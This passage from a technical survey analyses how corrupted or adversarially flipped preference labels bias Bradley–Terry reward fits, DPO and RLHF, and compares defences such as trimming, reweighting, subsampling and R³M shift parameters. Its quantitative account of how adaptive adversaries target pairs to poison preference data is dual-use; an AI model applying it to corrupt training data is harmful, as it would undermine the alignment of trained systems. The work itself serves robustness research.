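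This two-point argument works for any two clean distributions that are close enough. Wherever one distribution gives a kind of record less probability than the other does, the adversary adds bad records of that kind until the two match. If the total variation distance between the distributions is δ, this takes (1 − ε)δ of the observed probability. The adversary controls ε of that probability, so it can make the distributions match when δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1 this limit is 1/9, which is the gap between 5/9 and 2/3. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) turned this condition into a general lower bound on error. Under total-variation contamination, the adversary can move both distributions to their midpoint, so it can hide a total variation distance of up to 2ε.

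Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, give a test that works once the distance δ between the two candidate distributions exceeds 2ε. The analyst finds the set of outcomes that one candidate favours most over the other, counts how often those outcomes occur, and chooses the candidate whose predicted frequency is closer to the observed one. The two error probabilities sum to at most 4 exp(−½n(δ − 2ε)²), where n is the number of records. For example, deciding whether A beats C 80% or 50% of the time with ε = 0.1 takes about 900 comparisons to bring this bound to 5%. The analyst does not need to know ε, which is useful because, as Chen and colleagues note, ε cannot be estimated when Q is arbitrary.

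The redundancy in the Bradley–Terry model helps somewhat. If the A–B and B–C odds both appeared as low as possible, at 1.5, the A–C odds would have to be 2.25 to fit the model, but Huber contamination at rate 0.1 can't push them below 2.57. An adversary can still make true weights of 4 : 2 : 1 appear as 2.57 : 1.60 : 1 or 4.56 : 2.13 : 1. Both sets of odds fit the model exactly, so they would pass a consistency check. The order A, B, C is safe here because, with the same rate on each pair, a majority can reverse only if the better item's true probability of winning is below 0.556.

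Bateni and Dalalyan show that when records can be of s kinds, the best achievable error in total variation is of order √(s/n) + ε, where the first term comes from sampling noise and the second from contamination. The three-item example has six kinds of record, one for each winner of each pair. With 450 records, √(6/450) is about 0.12, so sampling noise and a contamination rate of 0.1 matter about equally. With 45,000 records, the noise term is about 0.01 and contamination dominates.

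They also prove that counting the records achieves this rate, even against an adversary that sees the data. Each false record is another win for somebody, so it shifts the observed frequencies by at most 1/n. In many problems a single absurd measurement can ruin an average, but a comparison has no absurd values. For the same reason, there are no outliers that a cleverer method could find and remove.

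Converting frequencies into scores can magnify the error. A small error in p changes the log-odds by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. This factor is 4 when the items are equally matched, 6.25 at p = 0.8 and about 100 at p = 0.99.

### What a flipped label does to the fit

An adversary that can only change outcomes has limited influence on a Bradley–Terry fit. Let m = θ_i − θ_j be item i's lead in score. A record in which i won contributes −log σ(m) to the loss, and one in which j won contributes −log σ(−m). Since σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m, the difference is

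−log σ(−m) − (−log σ(m)) = m.

Turning a win for i into a win for j therefore adds exactly m to the loss. This term is linear in m, so the flip leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged and pushes i's score down relative to j's with the same force whatever the two scores are. In the running example, the 45 false wins for B keep pushing in B's favour even after B overtakes A.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) base a defence on this property. They study DPO for models whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, up to a normalizing constant. If v is the difference between the features of the two responses, a flip shifts the gradient for that record by βv, whatever the model's parameters. The length of βv measures how much damage a flip could do, and the defender can calculate it before training without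 knowing which records the attacker flipped. Given an upper limit K on the number of flips, the method deletes the K records with the longest βv. A softer version reduces their weight instead.

The deletions protect against the worst flips but also discard honest data. Yang and colleagues bound these two effects separately. For N records, their simplest bound on the total gradient error includes the sum of the K largest damage scores, divided by N. But that quantity alone bounds the error of ordinary DPO with no defence, so the simple bound cannot show that deletion helps. Deletion can still help if the discarded records would have affected the model in much the same way as the rest. In their experiments, it helped most when the flips were concentrated on the high-damage records.

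With a neural network, a flip still adds m to the loss, but the gradient of m depends on the parameters, so the damage a flip could do is no longer fixed before training.

### Error bounds for corrupted labels

Zhou and colleagues, whose analysis of random flips is in the previous section, also bound the damage from arbitrary flips. They assume an adversary who can inspect the dataset and then change up to a fraction ε of the outcomes. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and x is the difference between the two responses' features, scaled to have length at most 1.

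The argument has two steps. At the true weights, each flip moves the average gradient by at most 1/n, so all the flips together move it by at most ε. The loss also curves upwards, which limits how far its minimum can move in response. If the curvature is at least γξ, up to a constant, the error in the fitted weights is at most of order

ε/(γξ) + (1/(γξ)) √(log(1/δ)/n),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. The second term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but the first Zhou and colleagues call a bias, and it remains.

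The constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of score differences that the model allows. If the largest allowed difference is B, then γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)). When B is log 4, the difference between A and C, γ is 0.16 and 1/γ is 6.25. When B is 5, 1/γ is about 150. Very lopsided comparisons are hard to learn from because the better item wins almost every time, so a few false upsets can greatly change the estimated gap.

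The constant ξ measures how well the comparisons cover the features. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ, which is the average squared feature difference in the direction where the pairs vary least. Uniform coverage means ξ is above zero. With one feature per item, and ignoring the free shift in the scores, ξ measures how well connected the comparison graph is. If C appeared in 2% of the records instead of two thirds, ξ would be about 33 times smaller, and corrupting that 2% would be enough to dictate every result involving C.

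Without uniform coverage, the bias is of order √ε/γ. This bound applies to the root-mean-square error in score differences over pairs like those in the data, because some directions in the weights may be impossible to learn. The square root arises because the adversary can concentrate its flips on a few pairs. Suppose two items are compared only with each other, and these comparisons make up a share w of the data. Reversing their odds from 2 : 1 to 1 : 2 requires flipping a share w/3 of the data and changes their score difference by 1.39, which contributes 1.39√w to the overall error. If w is a hundred times smaller, the adversary needs a hundred times fewer flips, but the error is only ten times smaller.

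Errors in the scores need not cause equally large losses in the final model. Zhou and colleagues point out that the known lower bound on the loss in expected reward is of order ε, so their √ε result may be improvable. Under uniform coverage, their dependence on ε is already optimal, and ordinary maximum likelihood achieves it.

These bounds are more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating its size. With d features, ξ is at most 1/d, so the bias term is at least εd/γ. For 100 features, 1% corruption and γ = 0.16, this lower limit is 6.25 before any constant factor. Two weight vectors that satisfy the model's limit can differ by at most 2.8, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

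The bounds also show why it matters whether corruption happens before or after random flips. Suppose a survey randomly flips answers at rate f for privacy, and the analyst corrects for it. The correction multiplies every change in a recorded outcome by 1/(1 − 2f). If the adversary acts after the privacy flips, the correction increases the bias by this factor. If it acts before, the flips dilute its changes and the correction restores them to their original size.

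Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 large on 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial decisions. At a flip rate of about 0.38 and 10% corruption, the trained model's win rate over its starting point was 64% when corruption came first and 59% when it came second. The gap agrees with the theory, but in their set-up corruption that came second also left more wrong labels overall, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order.

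### When the compared items can change too

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024), each record gives a preference between two trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The attacker may change the trajectories as well as the preference in up to a fraction ε of the records.

An attacker who can replace whole records is a more serious threat than one who can only flip labels. If nobody has compared the items in one group with those in another, the attacker can create a ranking between the groups by inventing a few comparisons, which is impossible by flipping labels. Replacing records can also reduce the curvature of the loss. If most of the information about a feature comes from a small share of the records, the attacker can overwrite those records and leave the feature's weight almost undetermined.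 This helps explain why Mandal and colleagues' theorem for uniform coverage requires ξ to be at least 5ε, a condition that Zhou and colleagues don't need for corrupted labels.

The method first filters out suspicious feature values and then fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the scores and the 1 − ε fraction of the records that together give the highest likelihood. The algorithm alternates between keeping the records most probable under the current scores and refitting the scores to those records.

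Under Bradley–Terry, trimming can remove genuine upsets, because they are among the least probable records. With the clean expected outcomes in the running example and ε = 0.1, the trimming step discards all 30 of C's wins over A and 15 other upsets. The fitted weights become about 11 : 3.4 : 1 instead of 4 : 2 : 1. If 45 records have been changed from "A beat B" to "B beat A", trimming that starts from the ordinary fit removes 45 of C's wins over B and none of the false records. The ratio of B's weight to A's then grows from 1.2 to about 2. Improbable records and corrupted records can therefore be quite different sets. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a large constant.

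For uniform coverage, Mandal and colleagues prove that the loss in expected reward is of order ε^(1−o(1))/ξ, which is slightly worse than proportional to ε. Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier proof of this result mistakenly used the largest slope of the logistic function instead of the smallest, and so omitted the factor 1/γ. The July 2026 version includes a factor that grows exponentially with the maximum length of the features.

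With weaker coverage, the bound of Mandal and colleagues is of order ε^(1/4), or √ε under a different coverage condition. The exponent is one quarter because the algorithm uses an existing robust planning method that returns only approximate values, so it must estimate gradients from them. A planner that returns gradients directly gives √ε. At 1% corruption, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is 0.32, so the difference could matter in practice.

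### Different assumptions under the same name

Authors use "Huber" and "ε-contamination" for quite different models, so it is risky to compare their guarantees by name.

| Work | Name for the model | What can change | Does the adversary see the data first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Huber's ε-contamination | The whole record | No |
| Mandal and colleagues | Huber contamination | The whole record | Yes |
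| Zhou and colleagues | Label corruption | The outcome | Yes |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | ε-contamination | The outcome, by reversal only | No |

Mandal and colleagues use Huber's name for a model in which the attacker can inspect the data and choose which records to alter, which Huber's definition does not allow. Their conference slides for the same paper (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) also apply the name to arbitrary corruption of a share ε of the data. Their guarantee therefore covers more kinds of corruption than Huber's model includes.

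*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) gives a narrower guarantee. It introduces Hölder-DPO, a version of DPO that gives little weight to records to which the model assigns low probability. Its "ε-contamination model" is a mixture in the form of Huber's, but the contaminating part contains only pairs whose preferred and rejected responses have been swapped. The paper also assumes that the true model gives these swapped pairs a probability close to zero. With this extra assumption, the method can estimate the contamination rate without clean data, which is impossible when Q is arbitrary.

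The assumption is reasonable if the better response almost always wins. It fails in the running example, where the true model gives randomly flipped records of A against C an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.68 for clean ones. For A against B, the averages are 0.44 and 0.56. A method that treats improbable records as mistakes would therefore also count many genuine wins by the worse response as errors, and could overestimate how much of the data is wrong.

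## Does it matter whether the adversary sees the data first?

A seller who buys fifty votes in advance is an oblivious adversary, because the seller must commit before seeing the data. An insider who can see the collected votes and edit them before the results come out is an adaptive adversary. The difference matters little when the analyst averages many independent records, but it can matter a lot when each pair has only a few comparisons, because the insider can look for pairs that a single changed record would reverse.

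### A price for every change

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, describe both kinds of adversary with a cost function ρ(x, y) for changing record x into record y. The function is zero when the record is left unchanged and infinite when the change is forbidden.

The adaptive adversary sees the clean records x_1, …, x_n and replaces them with y_1, …, y_n, subject to a limit on the average price:

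(1/n) Σ ρ(x_i, y_i) ≤ 1.

The oblivious adversary replaces the clean distribution P with another distribution P′, and the analyst receives independent draws from P′. The limit now applies to the expected value of ρ(x, y), which must be at most 1 under some joint distribution in which the clean record x follows P and the corrupted record y follows P′.

A contamination rate of ε means that every change uses 1/ε units of the adversary's budget. At ε = 0.1 each change uses 10 units, so the total budget of 450 for the 450 records in the running example allows 45 changes. This gives strong contamination if the adversary is adaptive and total-variation contamination if it is oblivious. Other models differ only in how many units each change uses. If the adversary can reverse outcomes but not invent comparisons, changing the pair would need an infinite budget. If it can only delete, the only change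 possible with a finite budget is turning a record into a blank. The number of units can also differ between records, for example if votes from verified accounts are harder to fake.

### The equivalence theorem

Suppose an algorithm works on n records against an oblivious adversary. To protect it against the adaptive adversary with the same prices, Blanc and Valiant have the analyst collect a larger set of m records, pick n of them at random after the corruption, and run the algorithm on those. They compare the two situations by asking any yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether the fit ranks A first. The highest probability of a "yes" that each adversary can bring about is the same to within a tolerance δ, and so is the lowest. A sufficient size for the larger dataset is

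m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / δ⁴).

The degree d is the largest number of forms that a single record can take after corruption, including its original form. If the adversary can only reverse winners, or only delete records, d = 2 however many items there are. LMArena's votes allow four verdicts, so d would be 4 and the bound four times larger than for reversals. If the adversary can replace whole records among 1,000 items, there are 999,000 combinations of pair and winner, and the bound is about 400 times larger than for reversals. Some dependence on d is unavoidable with this method, because Blanc and Valiant prove that in the standard models subsampling can fail unless m is at least n ln d, up to logarithmic factors.

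The theorem settles a question of principle, but the sample size it requires is far from practical. For n = 450, d = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ records before any constant factor. Blanc and Valiant still suggest that practitioners who are unsure which adversary they face should try subsampling. They also conclude that keeping a dataset private gives little more robustness than publishing it. That is true up to polynomial factors, but needing n³ times as much data would be expensive for anyone paying annotators.

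### Why a random subsample helps

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, posed the general question and gave an example in which an adversary that sees the data first is much more powerful. In a version for comparisons, an algorithm answers "yes" if A's number of wins is a multiple of 100. In a large sample, an adaptive adversary can force a "yes" by changing at most 50 records. An oblivious adversary can hardly move the probability of a "yes" from 1%, because it cannot know what the count will be. Subsampling removes the adaptive adversary's advantage here, because the adversary controls the count in the full dataset but not in the random subsample.

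The proof must also cover a harder case, in which two items are equally strong and the adversary may change half the records. After seeing the data, the adversary makes every record favour whichever item was ahead. Any two records the analyst picks then agree, yet each item is equally likely to win. No single oblivious adversary can reproduce this, because it would have to draw records independently from an even distribution, and two such draws disagree half the time. Tossing a coin to choose between two oblivious adversaries does reproduce it, if one always makes the first item win and the other always makes the second win.

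Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, every adaptive adversary is close to a random mixture of oblivious ones. At least one oblivious adversary in the mixture succeeds as often as the mixture does overall, so it does about as well as the adaptive adversary. To construct the mixture, they condition on the values of at most order √m corrupted records. Given those values, small groups of the remaining records are nearly independent, as they would be under an oblivious adversary. The values also carry little information about the rest of the clean sample, so the corruption still roughly fits the oblivious budget.

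The opposite direction is easier. An adaptive adversary can imitate an oblivious one by making the same random changes, but the oblivious adversary's budget holds only on average, so these changes sometimes exceed the adaptive adversary's fixed budget. Staying within that budget means undoing at most 5√m changes on average in a dataset of m records, and a small subsample will probably include none of the affected records.

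Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that algorithms which use the data only through estimated averages behave almost the same against both adversaries, even without subsampling. A Bradley–Terry fit with a fixed number of comparisons for each pair is one example, since it depends only on win totals, which amount to such averages. With plenty of data, subsampling before this fit would mostly throw away information.

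### Tasks in which seeing the data helps

For some tasks, an adaptive adversary forces the analyst to collect more data. Blanc and Valiant's example is estimating how many different values the data can take. Suppose a website wants to know how many people vote on it, and everyone votes equally often. With 10,000 voters, a sample of 300 votes contains four or five repeats on average, while with a million voters it would probably contain none. An oblivious adversary that removes half of the distribution cannot hide the repeats, because the remaining votes come from fewer people and so repeat more often. An adaptive adversary only has to delete the four or five repeated votes. In general, if there are up to k possible values, about √k records are enough against oblivious deletion, but about k are necessary against adaptive deletion. The degree here is only 2, so the gap does not come from giving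 the adversary many options.

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* shows a gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries in a more standard problem. The analyst sees points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in D dimensions and must decide whether its centre is at zero or at least a given distance away. When that distance and the contamination rate are both about 1/√D, the test needs about D^1.5 points against an oblivious adversary and about D² against an adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors. For D = 100, that is roughly 1,000 points against 10,000. Blanc and Valiant restate the result as n points against n^(4/3).

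The usual test adds up all the points and measures the length of the sum. Sampling error gives the sum of the honest points a random direction. An adaptive adversary can see this direction and place points along it or against it. An oblivious adversary must guess the direction, and in D dimensions a guess typically has a correlation of about 1/√D with the true one. The separation between the two adversaries remains even if the adaptive adversary can only add points.

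This result probably matters little for fitting Bradley–Terry scores, because it concerns testing and fitting scores is an estimation problem. Estimating the centre of the same distribution takes the same order of data against either adversary. The gap in testing also seems to vanish for fast algorithms, because a large class of them needs the larger sample even against the weaker adversary. A test of whether hundreds of items differ in strength at all would be closer to the Gaussian problem.

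### Malicious and nasty noise

In the theory of classification, two older adversaries differ both in what they see and in whether they choose which examples to corrupt. Under malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, each example is selected for corruption at random with probability ε. The adversary then replaces it, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt, so it can target the most informative ones.

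With unlimited computing time, a learner can reach about the same accuracy under malicious and nasty noise, because searching every candidate rule for the one that best fits the data gives an error of order ε under both. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc and colleagues therefore study efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

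If the learner must work for every distribution of inputs, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent. An efficient learner with error e under malicious noise can be turned into one with error at most 1.01(e(1 − ε) + ε) under nasty noise at the same noise rate ε. For ε = 0.1 and e = 0.11, this is about 0.2. For most problems, 0.11 and 0.2 are also the lowest errors that deterministic rules can guarantee under the two kinds of noise, so the converted learner is close to the best possible among such rules. The proof treats the removal of examples as a change in the distribution of inputs, which the learner can handle by assumption. Blanc and Valiant's theorem then handles the adversary's ability to see the data first.

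This argument fails if the learner only has to work for one fixed distribution, because removing examples changes that distribution. Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap can then be arbitrarily large. For any ratio r, there is a problem that an efficient learner can solve with malicious noise at some rate ε, but no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy on it with nasty noise at rate ε/r. The proof relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist, as does most of cryptography. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

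The constructed problem hides a secret key in the labels. A malicious adversary can add an example that contradicts a true one, but the learner then sees that this part of the key is in doubt. A nasty adversary replaces the true examples, so the learner receives a wrong part of the key without warning. The problem is artificial, and it is still an open question whether natural problems behave the same way.

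The gap shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate for learners whose output does not change when the same input is added once with each label. Ranking two items by wins minus losses has this property. Reversing 45 of A's 100 wins over B turns a score of 100–50 into 55–95, a lead of 40 for B. An adversary that can only add records needs 90 false wins for B to produce the same lead, at 100–140. A Bradley–Terry fit does not have this property, because one extra win each way pulls the two fitted scores together. These theorems assume one correct label for each input, so they apply to comparisons only by analogy.

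### Many comparisons of one pair, or a few of each

If the dataset consists of n comparisons of one pair, only the number of wins matters. An adaptive adversary can move the share of wins by at most ε, and an oblivious one can move the expected share by the same amount. The adaptive adversary also knows the sampling error, which is of order 1/√n, so it can target a precise share of wins.

Seeing the data first often helps the adversary very little. Suppose A and B meet 150 times, A's probability of winning is 2/3, and ε = 0.1. An adaptive adversary can reverse 15 of A's wins, which gives B a majority only if A originally won fewer than 90 comparisons. This happens about 4% of the time. An oblivious adversary that lowers A's probability of winning to 0.567 also gives B a majority about 4% of the time.

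The situation is different when the same budget covers many pairs with few comparisons each. Suppose an analyst compares each of 1,000 separate pairs three times and goes by the majority. If the better item wins each comparison with probability 2/3, it will win two to one in about 444 pairs, and changing one record overturns any of them. With 300 changes in 3,000 records, an adaptive adversary can overturn 300 pairs. An oblivious adversary doesn't know which pairs are close, so it wastes many of its changes. The table gives the largest expected number of extra wrong majorities that each adversary can cause at ε = 0.1, to the nearest ten.

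| Comparisons of each pair | Oblivious adversary | Adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 300 |
| 301 | 440 | 650 |
| 30,001 | 570 | 610 |

Both columns approach 600, because in the limit an adversary must change a sixth of a pair's records to overturn that pair. The ratio between the columns falls slowly, from 2 to 1.5 and then to 1.07, because the oblivious adversary has to change extra records in each pair in case the sampling error goes against it, while the adaptive adversary changes exactly as many as it needs.

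A version of subsampling helps in the first row. If the analyst keeps one random record from each pair, the kept record identifies the better item in at least 567 pairs on average, whichever 300 records the adversary changes. The majority rule is right in only about 441 pairs under the adaptive attack. Without an attack, however, the majority rule is right in 741 pairs and the single record in 667. Subsampling may therefore not be worthwhile if an adaptive attack is unlikely.

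For the same reason, if a leaderboard publishes individual votes or running totals while an item has only a few votes, an attacker can see where a small number of changes could alter the order.

### Records that are not independent

The equivalence theorem assumes that the clean records are independent draws from one distribution. Fixed designs and repeated annotators violate this assumption, so the theorem does not apply directly to most preference datasets.

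In a fixed design, the analyst decides in advance how often each pair will appear, so records on different pairs come from different distributions. If every pair appears equally often, a simple fix is to treat a whole round, in which each pair is compared once, as a single record. Corrupting a round then counts in proportion to the number of outcomes reversed in it. With three pairs, a round can take 2³ = 8 forms, so the degree rises from 2 to 8 and the factor (ln d)² grows ninefold. With 45 pairs, the factor grows 2,025-fold. In exchange, n and m count rounds instead of individual comparisons.

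The dependence between one annotator's answers is harder to deal with. If the annotators are a random sample, one could treat all of an annotator's answers as one record. But m would then be the number of annotators, which would have to grow with the fourth power of n, and few projects could recruit that many.

### Corruption before or after privacy randomisation

What an adversary sees also depends on when it acts. If annotators randomly flip some answers for privacy, an adversary that tampers with the answers before the flips sees the true preferences, while one that breaks into the database afterwards sees only the randomised answers. The second adversary knows less but can do more damage, because the analyst's correction for the flips magnifies its changes.

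Zhou and colleagues express the difference through a privacy parameter κ. Each answer stays true with probability e^κ/(e^κ + 1), so a smaller κ means more privacy and more flips. In their error bounds, corruption after the randomisation costs an extra factor of

(e^κ + 1)/(e^κ − 1).

This is the factor 1/(1 − 2f) for a flip rate f, written in terms of κ. It is 1.25 at κ = 2.2, where the flip rate is 0.1, and rises to 2.16 at κ = 1 and 20 at κ = 0.1.

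For example, suppose A beats C 80% of the time. If an adversary lowers this share by 5 points before the randomisation, the analyst's corrected estimate is 75% with unlimited data. At κ = 1, the randomisation turns 80% into about 64%. If the adversary instead waits until after the randomisation and lowers that figure by 5 points, the corrected estimate is 69%.

Zhou and colleagues prove only upper bounds on the error, so the true effect of seeing the data first could be smaller. They expect the factor to be unavoidable when the comparisons cover every feature direction, because it matches a known result for estimating a mean. They suspect that, without such coverage, a better analysis or method could reduce the factor to its square root, which would be 1.47 at κ = 1.

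### Budgets counted in flips

In the models so far, the dataset is complete before the analyst uses it. In online learning, the system chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, so the records are neither independent nor identically distributed. Researchers usually limit the adversary to a total of C flips instead of a share of the data.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that picks two options in each of T rounds and receives one preference between them. The adversary sees the chosen pair and the true outcome, then decides whether to flip it. In a 2021 model, the adversary saw the outcomes of all possible comparisons but had to act before the learner chose, so it could waste flips on pairs the learner didn't pick.

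The measure of success is regret, which is the total reward lost by not choosing the best option each time. For rewards that are a weighted sum of D features, Di and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

D√T/γ + DC/γ,

up to logarithmic factors, where γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. The flips add little as long as C is below about √T, which is 1,000 flips in a million rounds. If the adversary can flip a fixed share ε of the answers, then C = εT and the second term grows in proportion to T. The average loss per round then no longer shrinks to zero, as with a fixed contamination rate in an offline dataset.

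Their algorithm gives less weight to the comparisons the learner is most uncertain about. If the system has rarely compared long answers with short ones, one flipped record could largely determine its estimate of how much people value length. The learner calculates its uncertainty u about the difference between the two options and gives the record a weight of 1 or χ/u, whichever is smaller, where χ is a chosen threshold. Measured relative to the learner's uncertainty, C flips can then move the estimate by at most about χC. The threshold has to be lower when C is larger, so the learner must know or guess an upper limit on the number of flips.

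*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies this method to a learner whose objective is sensitive to bad outcomes. In each of K episodes, the learner acts for several steps and receives one comparison between the resulting trajectory and a fixed reference. The adversary sees the true answer before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C answers in total. The learner fixes each comparison's weight before the answer exists, so the adversary cannot increase a comparison's influence by flipping its answer.

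The learner's objective is the average reward over the worst share q of trajectories. When the system's environment is known and C is at least 1, regret is at most of order

(D/γ)√(K/q) + DC/(γq).

Counting only the worst fifth of outcomes therefore multiplies the penalty for flipped comparisons by 5, but the ordinary loss from learning by only about 2.2. Flips do more harm here because an error in the estimated reward can fall entirely on the trajectories in that fifth.

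Ni and Lai tested the method in a small simulated problem with 6,000 episodes, 20 flips and q = 0.2. Its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack. A version that allowed for corruption but gave every record equal weight had a regret of about 5,400 to 5,500. A third method, which ignored corruption, sometimes had lower regret than the robust ones, but its confidence sets were unreliable. With 80 flips and a known environment, they excluded the true reward at some point in all ten trials, while those of both robust methods always contained it.

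## What can be recovered when only some comparisons or pairs are corrupted?

Under sparse corruption, all but a few records, or all but a few pairs, follow the clean model exactly. The clean data may then make it possible to identify the corrupted data, so exact recovery is possible in principle. This works for corrupted pairs as long as, however the items are split into two groups, fewer than half of the pairs between the groups are corrupted. It works much less well for individual corrupted records, because a false record usually looks like a genuine upset.

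### A separate shift for each record

Suppose record k compares items i and j. The sparse model adds a shift δ_k to the difference in score, so that i wins with probability

σ(θ_i − θ_j + δ_k).

The shift δ_k is 0 for a clean record. A shift of −2.77 would change A's odds over C from 4 : 1 to 1 : 4. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) used such shifts to handle mislabelled examples in classification. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) applied them to reward models and called the method R³M.

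With one shift per record, the model has more unknowns than data, so the shifts could explain any set of outcomes. R³M therefore charges for them. If m_k is the recorded winner's lead in score, it minimizes

Σ_k [−log σ(m_k + δ_k) + λ|δ_k|].

The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets many shifts to exactly zero. For fixed scores, the best shift has a simple formula:

δ_k = max{log(1/λ − 1) − m_k, 0}.

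Increasing δ_k slightly lowers the first term at a rate of 1 − σ(m_k + δ_k) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. The shift therefore grows until the recorded outcome has probability 1 − λ, and stays at zero if the outcome was already at least that likely. With λ = 0.75, only records whose winner had less than a 25% chance receive a shift. Under the true weights, a win for C over A (20%) gets a shift of 0.29, and a win for C over B (33%) gets none. R³M alternates between this update and an ordinary training step for the reward model, so it adds little computation.

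### Which way the shift points

Bukharin and colleagues add δ_k to the lead of the recorded winner, whichever item that was. Suppose A meets C and the shift is 1.39. The formula gives the recorded outcome a probability of 0.94 if A wins and 0.5 if C wins. These add up to 1.44, so they can't be the probabilities of the two outcomes of one comparison. Tibshirani avoids this by attaching the shift to a fixed class, which here would be the item listed first. With the same shift, A then wins with probability 0.94 and C with probability 0.06.

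The choice does not affect the fitted scores. Once the outcome is known, a shift can improve the penalized fit only by making that outcome more likely, and the penalty is the same in either direction. The choice does matter for the theory, which assumes that a true shift existed before the outcome and helped to produce it. One step of the proof uses a bound on sampling error that requires the two probabilities to sum to one. This gap in the proof looks repairable, because s shifted records can add only a term of order s/n to the squared error, and the theorem already contains such a term.

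### What the R³M theorem guarantees

The theorem covers a finite set of prompts and responses with p separate rewards. At most s of the n records have a nonzero true shift, and both the shifts and the rewards are bounded. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in score differences, averaged over the records, is at most of order

(s + p)/n.

The same bound applies to the average squared error in the shifts. Clean data would give an error of order p/n, so up to about p outliers do not change the rate. The error goes to zero as the dataset grows if the number of outliers, s, grows more slowly than n. For example, s could grow as √n, with a thousand outliers in a million records. If a fixed share of the records are outliers, the bound does not go to zero. The constant in the bound also grows exponentially with the largest shift, and a record that an adversary flips with certainty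 would need an infinite shift.

The theorem for R³M sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss averaged over records, which is the same as λ = 1 in the sum above. At that value log(1/λ − 1) is minus infinity, so every estimated shift is zero and R³M reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards. The guarantee therefore holds for a fit that ignores corruption. It also cannot show that R³M finds the outliers, since an estimate with no outliers satisfies it. The rate agrees with the √ε bound of Zhou and colleagues for ordinary fits without uniform coverage.

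With a smaller λ, R³M differs from the ordinary fit because it caps each record's pull on the scores at λ. Without the cap, this pull equals the probability that the model gives to the other outcome, so the cap weakens every sufficiently surprising record, whether it is false or a genuine upset. The table shows the effect on the 450 expected outcomes of the running example, first without corruption and then with 45 of A's wins over B reversed.

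| Penalty λ | Weights A : B : C from clean data | Weights with 45 false records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary fit) | 4 : 2 : 1 | 2.5 : 3.0 : 1 |
| 0.75 | 4.2 : 2.0 : 1 | 2.5 : 3.0 : 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 : 2.8 : 1 | 3.8 : 5.7 : 1 |

At λ = 0.5, B's false lead over A grows from a ratio of 1.2 to 1.5. The method gives shifts to 135 genuine records: A's remaining 55 wins over B and all 80 of C's wins. It gives none to the false wins for B, which look normal because B leads in the fit.

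Widening the gaps can help when errors are scattered. If a tenth of all records flip at random, the ordinary fit gives 2.9 : 1.7 : 1, and R³M with λ = 0.57 restores 4 : 2 : 1. On clean data the same λ would exaggerate the gaps, and an analyst can't tell from these outcomes alone which case applies. The widening may partly explain why R³M did better than ordinary training in most of Bukharin and colleagues' experiments.

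The cap also cannot guarantee protection against random flips. After the best shifts are filled in, R³M's loss is a convex function of the recorded winner's lead that falls towards zero. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, discuss a theorem by Long and Servedio that for every loss of this kind, there are problems on which random flips make a linear model no better than guessing. A convex loss can avoid this only if it has no lower limit, as with the corrected loss for a known flip rate. Menon (2020), in *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, found that gradient clipping, a common training step that also limits each record's pull, does not protect even simple models from random flips.

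Shifts work best when the clean model gives a false record almost no probability. Tibshirani tested them on 62 tissue samples, nine of which biologists suspected were mislabeled. The method gave nonzero shifts to seven samples, all among those nine. Preference data rarely separate the two outcomes so clearly.

### A majority across every cut

The main results for corrupted pairs come from Agarwal and colleagues. In their model, the analyst compares each chosen pair L times and labels its edge in the comparison graph with the share of wins. The adversary knows the true weights and all the uncorrupted labels. It can change labels to any value, delete edges, and add edges between items that nobody compared.

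The paper's main theorem is that, in the limit of large L, where the clean labels are exact, the true weights are identifiable if and only if uncorrupted edges outnumber corrupted ones across every cut. A cut divides the items into two groups, and an edge crosses it if it joins items in different groups.

A majority is enough because two different sets of weights cannot both match most of the edges across every cut. For any two different sets, we can put two items in the same class when the sets agree on the ratio of their weights. Because the sets differ, there are at least two classes. Every edge between one class and the remaining items joins two items whose ratio differs between the sets, so its label can match at most one set. The two sets therefore cannot both match more than half of the edges across this cut. This makes the true weights the only ones that match a majority across every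 cut.

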